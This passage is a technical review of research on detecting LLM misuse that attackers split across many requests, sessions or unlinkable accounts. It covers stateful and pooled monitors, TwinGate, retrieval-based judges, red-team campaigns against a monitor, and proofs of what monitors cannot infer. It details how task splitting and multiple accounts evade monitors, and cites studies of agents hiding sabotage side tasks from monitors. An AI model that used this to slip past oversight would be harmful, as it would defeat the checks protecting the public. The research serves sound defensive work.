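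Shen and colleagues describe the published data as 800 distinct cases, half benign and half harmful, with 20 simulated conversations per case. That makes 16,000 conversations, but 20 versions of one case are much less informative than 20 different cases. Because half the cases are harmful, precision measured on this data is also not a usable estimate of precision on a real service, where harmful conversations are rare.

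TurnGate and the sequential monitor both work on a single dialogue. Sun and colleagues point out that such monitors got their good results in settings where they could see the whole history from which the attacker combines answers. If the parts arrive in separate sessions, neither monitor can connect them without access to the earlier sessions.

### Longer histories can make the judge worse

One remedy is to put all of a user's sessions into the judge's context. Models can now read far more than the 32,000 tokens that Brown and colleagues assumed, but they don't necessarily judge better when given more text.

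In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened the records of agent runs on a bank-transfer task from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for sabotage by AI agents. They then compared the average suspicion scores that monitors gave to malicious and benign runs. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign runs higher scores on average than malicious ones. The researchers attribute this to the monitors relying on rough signs of suspicion, which work less well as the text grows.

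Their remedy has two stages. The first extracts facts from the record into a ledger, and the second judges the ledger. In records of more than 50,000 tokens, this raised the gap between the average scores of malicious and benign runs from about 0 to more than 1.5 points for every model they tested. However, a gap between averages doesn't show how many benign runs still score above the alarm threshold. The experiment also uses only one task, in which the offender is the agent, not the user. But Pramod and colleagues got their best timing from a similar two-stage design, the one that judges selected quotations, so the benefit is more likely to be real.

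*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found large differences between models when it varied the length of agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict this. In another condition, harmful and harmless sessions contained exactly the same evidence. Accuracy there stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, because extra text can't help if it is equally likely to come from either kind of session.

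In a related experiment on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), whose work Pramod and colleagues summarise, had an agent spread a hidden side task over a series of code changes. A monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the side task, while monitors that were only given more of the history missed it.

These findings suggest that the buffer is a sensible design, since it gives the judge a selection instead of the full history. But 30 requests of 1,000 tokens total about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length at which the monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* began to fail. A provider would have to test whether its own judge works reliably on a buffer of that size, let alone on a year of someone's conversations.

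### What carries over to a real service

The 2025 benchmark creates each simulated user by sampling requests at random. Real attackers work on a project over days or weeks, return to earlier problems and react to refusals, which might make them easier or harder for a judge to detect. As in the test of single fragments, the benign requests also cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. The AUC of 0.86 therefore measures how well the judge can tell an attacker from a biologist, and doesn't predict how well it would work across a whole service.

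Fifty biology questions is also a small sample. When a success rate is near 50%, it gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for how the attack would do on other questions of the same kind. That is precise enough to show that splitting raised GPT-5's success rate from almost nothing to about half, but not to say much about small differences between attacks or between monitors. The trained Llama Guard also had an advantage, because its training data included a fifth of the fragments, both harmful and harmless. A provider can train on campaigns it has already caught, but the next attacker may want something quite different.

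The judges in that experiment are now old. A current model would probably do better than Llama-3-70B, since the larger judge gained much more from the buffer than the smaller one. The 2026 results for sequential monitors also suggest this, although they come from an easier set of tasks. The free models available to attackers have improved too, and the figures for Qwen3-235B show that this can remove the uplift the monitor was meant to prevent.

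AUC and precision do not measure whether a monitor flags an attacker before the harmful task is complete. Brown and colleagues define success that way, but their figures come from classifying a sampled history. A monitor that needs ten suspicious requests to be confident would score well in such a test but fail to stop a task split into six requests, though it might still stop the attacker's next task.

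A buffer with no time limit also puts heavy users at a disadvantage, because they have more chances to fill it with requests that look alarming out of context. The experiment stopped at 400 requests per user. A provider could correct for heavy use by discarding old entries or adjusting the threshold to the length of the history, but the first option would bring back part of the window's weakness.

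The most important assumption is that each person has one stable account. Brown and colleagues defend it as a baseline because opening many accounts takes money and effort, may run into identity checks, and can itself look abnormal. But the Iranian spyware developer in Anthropic's September report had accounts in 16 organisations. Unless the provider linked them or pooled requests across accounts, the project would have been split among 16 separate buffers. The assumption also fails when a company's account serves thousands of end users whom the company doesn't label. The account's buffer would then collect the 30 most alarming requests from all these unrelated people, and the judge would assess them as one person's work.

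## Experiments with monitors that pool requests from many accounts

A provider can also pool requests from all accounts and look for groups of requests that fit together. Spreading a project over 16 accounts, as the Iranian spyware developer did, would then offer less protection, provided the monitor linked the pieces. But the monitor might also treat strangers, like the three hobbyists in the first section, as one offender.

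Three systems from 2026 pool requests from many accounts. Brown and colleagues' online stateful monitor, published in May, adds up weak signs of misuse from many agent sessions. The other two rely on specially trained encoders, small models that turn texts into embeddings. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Sun and colleagues cited in earlier sections) describes an encoder that works without any account data. Liao and colleagues use their encoder to find past requests that serve the same hidden aim, then have a language model judge them.

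### Adding up suspicion

The online stateful monitor runs while the user waits for an answer. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar earlier material. It then takes the cluster nearest to the new request and other closely related clusters, removes duplicates and adds up the highest scores. If the total passes a threshold, a language model judge reads the most suspicious entries together. A high enough score on the new request alone also triggers a review, but most requests never reach the judge.

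Suppose the threshold for a cluster's total score is 2, and an ordinary monitor acts only on a score above 0.9. Seven requests from seven accounts, each scoring 0.3, would pass the ordinary monitor. If they land in the same cluster, their scores total 2.1 and the judge reviews them. Removing duplicates prevents a mildly suspicious question from reaching the threshold just because a thousand students have asked it.

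For each entry, the judge receives the suspicion score, a session identifier and an excerpt of the text. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence supported by several sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to deny a request merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or security exercises. The system therefore needs to link each request to a session but does not need the user's identity. Brown and colleagues warn in the instructions that the policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive work.

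### Results as harmless traffic grows

The researchers tested the monitor by hiding distributed attacks in simulated data-centre traffic, with either 10 or 100 harmless items for every harmful one. They compared the monitor with a standard one that scores one context at a time.

| Harmless items per harmful item | Recall, stateful | False positives, stateful | Recall, standard | False positives, standard |
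|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Pooling raised recall by up to 12 percentage points at the lower ratio and by about 11 at the higher one. In the last row, the two monitors catch the same share of campaigns, but the standard one flags more than twice as many harmless conversations.

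Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. The table also shows that high recall then comes with more false positives. With 10 harmless items per harmful one, the monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false positive rate of about 3% or less. With 100 harmless items per harmful one, catching 85.0% required a false positive rate of 4.30%. This is probably because each cluster fills with harmless entries, and the mildly suspicious ones make the attack harder for the judge to pick out.

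On a real service, the harmful share would be even smaller. The imaginary service in the first section had one attacker for every 10,000 users, and nobody has published results for this monitor at such a ratio. Brown and colleagues suggest that the provider filter the traffic first. For example, if the monitor received only security-related requests, a larger share of them would be harmful, but the remaining harmless users would be the security engineers it is most likely to mistake for attackers. Without such a filter, even the strict setting would wrongly flag 147,000 conversations a day on a service with 10 million harmless ones.

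The monitor also caught attacks sooner. At the higher ratio, with the looser setting, its slowest detections (the 99th percentile) came after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The researchers report this as an improvement of about 30%. They also say the monitor flags misuse before its most harmful stages, which matters because 25 steps are enough to do a good deal of damage.

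Some attackers gain little from a distributed attack. The open model GLM-5 solved 90% of ten hard exercises alone, and 90% when it directed several GPT-5.2 agents and disguised what they were working on. As with Qwen3-235B on the biology questions, a perfect monitor would have made no difference to an attacker with that model. A weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the exercises alone but 37% with the disguised help. Its rate fell to 20% when the researchers divided the work most finely, so an attacker who splits a task further to escape detection may also fail more often. Ten exercises is a small sample, but the difference between the two attackers is very large.

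### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Adaptive attacks defeated all four image defenses that Feng and colleagues tested in 2023, so a new stateful defense needs testing against people who try to evade it. Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the online monitor, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identifiers. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and clear the monitor's memory, which gave them far more help than a real attacker would have.

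The testers found that parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge's review. They also found that ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false positives. To address these faults, the researchers made the system consult related clusters together, remove duplicates and pass on only the most suspicious entries.

In 644 sessions, testers tried to deceive the judge itself, and the monitor caught 528 of them (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within a single conversation. More surprisingly, it helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try many variants, often under different accounts, and the judge receives these variants together.

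The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material from other sessions accumulated. The rate also rose between the shortest conversations and those of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, but then levelled off. Evidence from another session therefore seems to help the monitor more than extra text from the same one. The levelling off agrees with the evidence in the previous section that a longer history does not reliably help a judge.

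Brown and colleagues write that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise, or has strong jailbreaks, can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Teaching an encoder to recognise a shared purpose

The online monitor helps most when the parts of an attack resemble each other, for instance because they concern the same target. An ordinary embedding may then put them in the same cluster, but it is less likely to do so with the robot builder's questions about batteries and motors. Liao et al. and the TwinGate team therefore trained their encoders on tasks that a model had already split into parts.

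Liao and colleagues started from MiniLM, a small open encoder with 22 million parameters. In each training step, they took two questions from each of many tasks. The encoder learned to place the two questions from one task close together and away from questions from other tasks. They did this for both harmful and harmless tasks, so the robot builder's questions would be close together whether or not the robot was forbidden.

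TwinGate's training draws together only the parts of harmful tasks. It starts from a larger encoder and a standard measure of error, known as a contrastive loss. For a harmful fragment *i*, the loss is

loss(i) = average over p of −log [ e^(s(i,p)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(i,j)/τ) ].

Here *s* is the similarity of two embeddings, *p* runs over the other parts of the same harmful task, and *j* runs over every other text in the training batch. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when the other parts of the task are much more similar to *i* than the rest of the batch is.

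In a simple example, τ = 0.1 and the batch has only two other texts: a second part of the same task, with similarity 0.8, and a harmless request, with similarity 0.2. The fraction in brackets is e^8 / (e^8 + e^2) ≈ 0.998, and the loss is about 0.002. If the harmless request also had similarity 0.8, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, which lowers the harmless request's similarity.

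Harmless requests appear only in the sum over *j*, never as *i* or *p*, so training never pulls two of them together. Sun and colleagues also tried drawing harmless tasks together in the same way as harmful ones, and performance collapsed. Liao's encoder can group harmless tasks without this problem because a judge decides afterwards whether the group is harmful. TwinGate treats closeness itself as the evidence of misuse, so related but innocent requests must not end up close together.

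Two parts of a task may have almost nothing in common, so both teams needed many examples to connect them. TwinGate also included the complete harmful task in its training. Each part shares something with the whole, so training that pulls every part towards the whole also brings the parts closer to each other. Results were substantially worse without the complete task. The researchers left complete tasks out of the test because an attacker who splits a task does not send the whole thing to the service.

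### From similarity to a verdict

In Liao and colleagues' system, the encoder fetches the one, three or five past requests closest to the new one. A general-purpose language model then reads them all, writes a one-sentence guess at the task behind them and labels that task harmful or benign. The model is told to answer "benign" if the requests share no coherent purpose, which gives the system some protection when the encoder fetches the wrong requests.

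TwinGate has no such judge. It keeps two embeddings of every earlier request, along with the verdict it gave. One embedding comes from the trained encoder and represents the purpose of the request. The other comes from a frozen encoder, which the researchers did not train further, and represents its literal meaning. For each new request:

1. The system uses the frozen encoder to find the earlier request with the closest literal meaning. If the two are near-repeats, the new request inherits the verdict on the earlier one.
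2. Otherwise it finds the nearest earlier request in the trained encoder's embeddings. If the similarity exceeds a second threshold, it blocks the new request; if not, it allows it.
3. It stores both embeddings and the verdict for later comparisons.

The earlier request in step 2 may have looked harmless. An attacker's first fragment always passes because it has no earlier part to match, and the second fails because it is too close to the first. Without inheritance, if a thousand people asked the same battery question, the system might block everyone but the first person because the later requests would be very close to the first.

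Inheritance also spreads mistakes. If TwinGate wrongly blocks the first person to ask a question, it will block everyone who later asks nearly the same question. And because it ignores accounts, it cannot distinguish an attacker who asks about batteries and motors from a hobbyist who asks about batteries after a stranger has asked about motors. Researchers later tested this weakness with matched benign requests.

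### What TwinGate caught

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It contains parts of 8,681 harmful tasks from four public benchmarks, parts of about 250,000 harmless tasks, and about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests. The same three models split both kinds of task into parts, so the encoder could not tell harmful tasks from harmless ones by the splitting model's writing style. The researchers kept a harmful task only if the combined answers to its parts received the highest rating for being both harmful and usable.

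TwinGate was tested on a held-out tenth of the tasks, which it received as one anonymous stream. It could compare each request only with earlier ones. It caught more than 76% of the harmful tasks, meaning it blocked at least one part of each, and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

The first block came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received about 1.65 answers. Since the first request always passes, the earliest possible position is 2. The researchers also tried requiring more than one earlier match before a block:

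| Earlier matches required | Recall | Average position of the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

They chose to require one match because waiting for more releases more answers and, in this test, also misses more tasks. The harm from releasing 1.65 answers depends on the task. If the task has six parts, all necessary, the attacker gains very little, but a task with two parts might be nearly finished.

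TwinGate did even better against a live attacking program, whose success rate fell from about 99% to about 9%. The program made many failed attempts, and each added a request to the store that later requests could match. A patient human attacker might leave fewer requests to match. Attackers who adapted their requests to the defense, including one with a full copy of the trained encoder, succeeded at most 18% of the time. When the researchers tried to fill the store with requests designed to get innocent users blocked, the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%.

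That rate may be higher on real traffic, though, because the researchers excluded harmless requests that the source datasets or a safety classifier had marked as possibly unsafe. Those requests are probably the most likely to resemble part of an attack. The researchers also removed repeated requests, so the test shows little about how well inheritance would handle the enormous number of repeated questions on a real service. They say TwinGate would be unusable there without inheritance.

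Even at a false positive rate of 0.2%, TwinGate would block about 20,000 legitimate requests a day on a service that receives 10 million, affecting up to 20,000 people. If the same traffic included 100 harmful tasks, TwinGate would catch about 76 of them. Counting one correct block for each task caught, about one block in 260 would be correct.

Sun and colleagues also tested a window monitor like those in the previous section, and found that it wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. But a window over an anonymous stream mostly contains requests from unrelated people, so this comparison does not show how a window would perform on one user's history. To check whether TwinGate had merely learned the habits of the three models that split the tasks, they left one of those models out of the training data. TwinGate did only slightly worse on the tasks that model had split. This is encouraging,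 but the training data still included a closely related model.

### What intent-aligned retrieval caught

Liao and colleagues tested their encoder on 2,005 questions from 334 DecomposedHarm tasks, half of them harmful tasks. They had a model reword the questions so that the encoder could rely less on similar wording. They then removed each question from the store in turn and checked how many other parts of the same task the encoder would fetch.

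On average, the trained encoder found 64.9% of the other parts among the ten closest questions, compared with 53.0% for untrained MiniLM and 58.8% for the best of the other standard encoders, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Training on the right examples therefore helped more than using a bigger encoder, but over a third of the parts were still missing from the top ten.

Four language models then judged each question together with the five closest ones. The last column shows the recall when the researchers supplied five questions chosen at random from the same task instead:

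| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Recall with questions from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 72% | 14.4% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 74% | 8.6% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95% | 59% | 3.5% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 77% | 9.0% | 78% |

More context helped every judge. With only one retrieved question, recall was between 39% and 54%. Larger judges did not always catch more. Qwen3-14B raised the fewest false alarms but missed over 40% of the harmful questions.

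The researchers conclude that retrieval matters most, but the last column suggests that the judges limit the results at least as much at this point. Even when every question it received came from the right task, Llama-3.1-8B missed more than a fifth of the harmful questions, and better retrieval had already raised its recall to within about a point of that result. The column does not set a strict upper limit, because random questions from the right task are not necessarily the most revealing ones. With one or three questions, the encoder's selection produced higher recall than the random one.

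The test's design may also partly explain that last result. Half the tasks in the store were harmful, so a question fetched from the wrong task could still make the judge suspicious, though for the wrong reason. In a real store, nearly all questions fetched from the wrong task would be harmless. The precision figures also depend on the share of harmful tasks. If only one question in 1,000 belonged to a harmful task, Llama-3.1-8B's precision would drop from 91% to under 1% at the same recall and false positive rate.

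A second experiment placed the questions among 50,000 real user queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. With the researchers' own encoder, the closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the best standard encoder. Adding the parts of 24 other tasks to the store lowered the figure to 91.0%. Adding five close lookalikes from other tasks for each question lowered it to 77.2%. A few requests that resembled the right ones therefore reduced accuracy much more than the large amount of unrelated traffic did. The researchers chose the lookalikes with their own encoder, which made the test particularly hard for it, but it still did better than the others.

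With both kinds of distraction, the five encoders found a correct closest match for 88 to 96% of the questions from harmless tasks, but only 51 to 62% of those from harmful tasks. The average hides this gap, which is worrying because a monitor needs to group the harmful questions correctly. The WildChat experiment also tested only retrieval, so it does not show how often a judge would flag the people who wrote those 50,000 queries for misuse.

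Liao and colleagues also argue that larger models increase the risk from misuse split across requests, because their better answers to harmless-looking questions can add up to a more useful answer to the harmful one.

### Why the headline numbers cannot be ranked

In their main results, the three systems have recall between about 59% and 87% and false positive rates from under 0.2% to over 14%. These results are not directly comparable because the experiments count different things on different traffic, though TwinGate's look clearly the best.

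| | Online stateful monitor | TwinGate | Intent-aligned retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catch | A denial of any harmful request in a campaign | A block on any part of a task | A harmful verdict on one question |
| What the false positive rate counts | Harmless conversations | Harmless requests | Questions from harmless tasks |
| Harmless traffic | Simulated data-centre traffic | Public instruction and chat datasets, filtered for safety and duplicates | Parts of harmless tasks; real queries only in the retrieval test |
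| Harmful tasks | Computer-security exercises carried out by agents | Requests from public safety benchmarks, split into questions | Harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, split into questions |
| Order of requests | As they arrive | As they arrive | All other parts already in the store |

The false positive rates are hard to compare because TwinGate's is per request and the online monitor's is per conversation. If a conversation has ten requests and errors are independent, TwinGate's rate of 0.2% per request becomes about 2% per conversation. That is within the range of the online monitor's results, so TwinGate's apparent tenfold advantage disappears. Errors tend to cluster in particular conversations, which would make TwinGate's true rate per conversation lower, but no experiment has measured that rate.

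Liao's 77% recall is for single questions, and the tasks have six questions on average. If flagging any one question counts as catching the task, the system will catch far more than 77% of harmful tasks. But it will also flag more harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 9% per question and independent errors, 43% of harmless six-question tasks would have at least one question judged harmful.

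Liao's experiment also gives the judge an advantage that the other experiments do not. When the judge assesses the first question of a task, the store already contains the rest, which a real attacker would not have asked yet. The experiment therefore shows how well the system could recognise a task once the other parts are available, but not how early it would stop an attack. TwinGate's 2.65 requests and the online monitor's 25.4 steps do measure timing, but they are not directly comparable, because the first is an average position among short questions and the second describes the slowest detections among the actions of software agents.

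When a monitor judges each request alone, its false positive rate does not depend on the number of attackers, provided the harmless traffic stays the same. A pooled monitor's error rates can change with the number of attackers, the number of ordinary users and how much those users' interests overlap, because other people's requests can make one person's request look suspicious. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied a related problem, using real chat traffic to test pooled monitors against groups of accounts that copy a model. It found no usable detector when those accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total.

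The harmful tasks also differ in realism. Success on the security exercises is easy to verify, and for the testing exercise Brown and colleagues chose ones that GPT-5.2 could generally solve and the weaker model could not. But a student might legitimately work on the same exercises, and finding a planted answer in a test environment is very different from breaking into a company. TwinGate's tasks cover many more kinds of harm, but some come from HarmBench, and an attacker could do many of the HarmBench tasks with a weak, unmonitored model. People checked DecomposedHarm's harmful tasks, but the parts were produced by a model following instructions, not by someone pursuing a project over several weeks.

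Ranking the three systems fairly would require running them on the same traffic, with the same attacks and the same definition of a catch. Pramod and colleagues have only just begun to build a common benchmark for misuse monitors, and their experiments put each attack in a single conversation. For now, comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments. The within-experiment comparisons show that pooling can catch attacks that a monitor of single contexts misses, and that an encoder trained on split tasks finds related requests better than a standard one. None of the three experiments kept the requests the same and changed only whether one group or several independent users had sent them. Sun and colleagues ran that test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, using an adapted version of the online monitor's clustering.

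## What a monitor can and cannot infer from requests alone

Three accounts with no visible connection each send a service one request on the same afternoon, each for a different part of a program. Together, the three answers make up a forbidden tool. One person may control all three accounts and combine the answers on a computer the service can't observe, or three strangers may each need one part for ordinary work and never see the other two answers.

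Sun and colleagues prove that a monitor can't tell from the service's records which of these has happened. They then work out how much protection is still possible, which depends largely on how legitimate users behave.

### Two situations with the same record

The proof follows the monitor's decisions in order. Request A arrives with the same text, account label and timing in both situations, so the monitor makes the same decision about it, assuming any random numbers it uses are also the same. The record is therefore still identical when B arrives, and the same reasoning applies to C. If the monitor allows all three requests, it lets an attacker finish the tool in the first situation and serves three honest customers in the second. If it blocks C, it stops an attack in the first situation and turns away an innocent person in the second. Blocking everything would prevent the attack, but the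 provider still wouldn't learn whether there had been one.

The monitor in the proof is far more capable than any real one. It has the text and time of every request, the account labels, the technical data the service collects and its own earlier decisions. It has unlimited memory and computing power, and can identify without error which piece of a forbidden task each request would supply. The only information it lacks is who combines the answers. The proof also assumes that the attacker has accounts the service can't link, and that no single account obtains enough to complete the task.

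Better embeddings don't help a monitor distinguish between people who send identical requests, because the service computes embeddings from the requests alone. The same is true of classifier scores, summaries and a larger judge model's assessment. The model's draft answers also don't show who will combine them. This argument doesn't apply to evidence from outside the requests, such as proof of identity or a trustworthy record of what someone did with an answer.

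*Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what a user has become able to do across sessions instead of what the user claims to want. In its example, several innocuous-sounding jobs produce files that together form a working phishing kit. This tracking could help a monitor recognise that A, B and C fit together, but the monitor in the proof already does that perfectly and would still have to determine whether the three pieces belong to one person.

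The proof shows that both situations are possible, not that they are equally likely. A provider can block a request without being certain if the odds of misuse are high enough, and those odds depend on how often strangers produce the same pattern by chance. Khilar gives a limit on detection for networks of accounts that copy a model. If a group of honest users who look exactly like the campaign turns up in a share π of weeks, a monitor that raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can catch the campaign with probability at most α/π. With false alarms in 1% of weeks and such a group in one week out of five, the monitor catches at most 5% of campaigns. If such a group appears in only one week out of 200, α/π exceeds 1 and the formula imposes no limit.

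Honest groups of this kind exist. In Khilar's tests on real chat traffic, some simulated groups of accounts were only testing a model on a set of school mathematics problems. The monitor detected these groups in about 80% of weeks, as often as it detected copying. Hundreds of students can also ask about the same problems before a homework deadline.

When a copying campaign differs even slightly from honest traffic, the evidence builds up over time. By Khilar's formula, the best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D measures how far the weekly traffic departs from normal. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. A campaign that sends millions of requests may well run that long. A split-up task may need only four answers, so the attacker could finish before a small difference produced enough evidence to detect.

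### What protection costs in wrong blocks

Sun and colleagues calculate the best possible defense when nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from matched benign ones. Suppose an attacker needs three pieces, A, B and C, and requests each once, while honest users send 10 requests for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. The monitor only has to withhold one piece, and withholding A blocks the fewest honest requests. Because it can't tell which request for A is the attacker's, it must block all 11, including 10 of the 70 honest requests, or 14%.

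A provider that won't accept this many wrong blocks can apply the rule only some of the time, at random. The lowest attack success rate it can achieve is then

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the number of matched benign requests the provider is willing to block on average. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task, here 10. If the provider limits blocking to 1% of the 70 honest requests, B is 0.7 and the attack success rate is 93%. More computing power would not lower that rate.

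The provider does much better when legitimate users are recognisable. If the people who ask for A are mostly engineers at firms that have used the service for months, the monitor can allow requests from familiar groups and block an unfamiliar account's first request for A. This might turn away a few new customers, but their requests are few compared with those from regular customers. If legitimate users also come from unfamiliar accounts, the same rule blocks them just as it blocks attackers.

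Using the tasks from their experiment, Sun and colleagues calculated that stopping every attack required blocking about 0.80% of matched benign requests when these came from persistent groups, but 17.54% when each user's requests came from a new group. They also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. With wrong blocks limited to 1%, the rule against unfamiliar groups left a median attack success rate of 80%, with most groupings between 36% and 91%. All these figures assume attackers get one attempt at each piece. When they can try repeatedly and learn from the service's decisions, the advantage largely disappears.

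### Testing ten policies

The experiment used synthetic programming tasks that ran only in a closed test environment. Each task had to meet the three conditions described in the first section, and its pieces had to work and fit together. The researchers had models write benign requests for the same pieces and ran the resulting code to check that it did the same job. They kept 91 tasks, made up of 365 pieces of functionality, with 11,393 matched benign requests. They used 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from WildChat, as background traffic.

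To keep monitors from succeeding by recognising an attacker's style of writing, the researchers held the stream of requests fixed and rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's. A policy passed if it stopped attacks while blocking at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of background requests. The ten policies included a baseline with no defense and a privileged monitor that had the correct list of which request supplied which piece. These are the results for the 21 tasks in the main evaluation, with one attempt per piece:

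| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests wrongly blocked | Background requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier, current request only | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian (a safety classifier), current request only | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters and a judge, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
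| Running summary and a judge | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge that reads descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Ledger of neutral descriptions and a judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison with a stored example of each piece | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Privileged monitor, one ledger for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

No policy both stopped the attacks and stayed within the limits. The best policy within the limits, the running summary, prevented fewer than 3% of attacks. Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain this. On 11 further families of tasks, the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and the best monitor still let 96% of attacks succeed when it could block at most 1% of matched requests. To stop every attack, it had to block 65% of those requests.

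The privileged monitor's results are the most informative because it makes no mistakes about what a request is for. It stopped every attack when it kept one ledger for all accounts, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the matched benign requests. With a separate ledger for each account, it blocked none of those requests but missed every attack that used unlinked accounts. A comparison monitor that was also given hidden information about who received each answer stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

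The other monitors also had trouble distinguishing attackers' requests from matched benign ones. Several were good at telling requests that supplied a piece of a forbidden task from background traffic, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But across 1,381 threshold settings on the further tasks, the median monitor blocked attackers' requests only 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

The comparison of practical monitors has serious weaknesses, however. All the matched requests began with the same 162 characters, which were missing from the original attack requests. Some monitors could use this text to tell the two apart almost perfectly, but deleting it reduced the AUCs to between 0.49 and 0.54. Rotating the attacker's role kept this flaw from giving monitors a false advantage in the main results. But four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the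 matched requests, those characters contained only introductory background, so the judge never reached the request itself. The judge also had only 2 billion parameters. A better judge with a longer input would probably recognise the pieces more reliably, though it would still have the privileged monitor's problem.

Rotating the roles also builds in the experiment's main assumption, that nothing in the requests identifies the attacker, so the results cannot show how often that is true. Models generated the matched benign requests, and no public dataset shows how many real users ask for the same pieces. The results depend heavily on this number. On the further tasks, the running summary reduced attack success to 40% with only one matched benign request per attack request. With about 11 or 12, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed.

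### Why two limits are better than one

The two kinds of wrong block combine into one rate:

overall wrong blocks = (matched share × rate for matched requests) + (background share × rate for background requests).

If matched requests make up 2% of legitimate traffic and the service is exactly at both limits, it wrongly blocks 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.51% of legitimate requests. At 10 million legitimate requests a day, that is 51,000 wrong blocks, of which only 2,000 affect matched requests.

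On the same traffic, the privileged monitor's overall rate would be 0.02 × 22.3% + 0.98 × 0%, or about 0.45%. It would look slightly better than a service at the two limits, even though it refuses more than one in five people who need this particular help.

A provider might still choose the privileged monitor's trade-off for the worst kinds of misuse, if it could build such a monitor. Refusing a fifth of certain requests from virologists could be acceptable if it reliably prevented help with a biological weapon. Refusing that share of ordinary programming requests would be much harder to justify. The theory doesn't require the 1% limit, which is a judgement about acceptable service.

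### Why TwinGate did well in its own test

TwinGate caught most harmful tasks in its original evaluation and wrongly blocked very little, but in the ten-policy test it could stay within the limits only by blocking nothing. These results are compatible because the harmless traffic in the two evaluations was very different. Bowen Sun is the first author of both papers.

The harmless requests in the TwinGate paper came from filtered public datasets. Some were parts of larger tasks, but those tasks were harmless and about other subjects. In the paper's example, an arsonist asks why outdated wiring makes house fires more likely. An electrician could ask the same question, but the researchers didn't deliberately include requests from such people. TwinGate therefore had to distinguish pieces of harmful tasks from mostly unrelated requests, which it could do partly by subject matter. Its false positive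 rate is closer to the background rate in the later test than to the rate for matched requests.

TwinGate's later failure was also partly due to the adapted version processing only the first 64 tokens of requests that typically ran to well over 1,000. After the researchers corrected this and related faults, its AUC for recognising pieces of forbidden tasks against background traffic rose to 0.78. Its AUC for telling the original attack requests from matched benign ones was 0.50, and it still had no useful setting within both limits. TwinGate was also trained on short questions, not long programming requests, so its score in this test is a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of misuse. The evidence that it can't tell the arsonist from the electrician comes mainly from the theory.

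### Measuring what each answer gives away

Counting pieces treats a task as either complete or incomplete. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer each answer brings someone to forbidden knowledge. They define the leakage about a harmful question as

leakage = p(after) × log [ p(after) / p(before) ],

where *p* is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after using the service. If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has little idea of the answer.

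The team tested this on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. A small model queried a larger one for the answers while the classifier checked both requests and replies. In biology, splitting the questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 with one small model, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. It also set off fewer warnings, about 0.3 per attack instead of 1.2. Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, though one difference was too small to rule out chance.

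To guarantee safety, a provider has to limit the total leakage over all of an attacker's requests. If it can't link them, it must set the same small limit, ε, for every request. Glukhov and colleagues show that the total over *k* requests is then at most *k*ε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on each other. Ignoring that term, a provider that wants to keep the total to at most 1 must set ε to 0.05 for 20 requests, or 0.005 for 200. A provider that could link the requests might be able to keep a running total instead, and answer normally until the user approached the limit.

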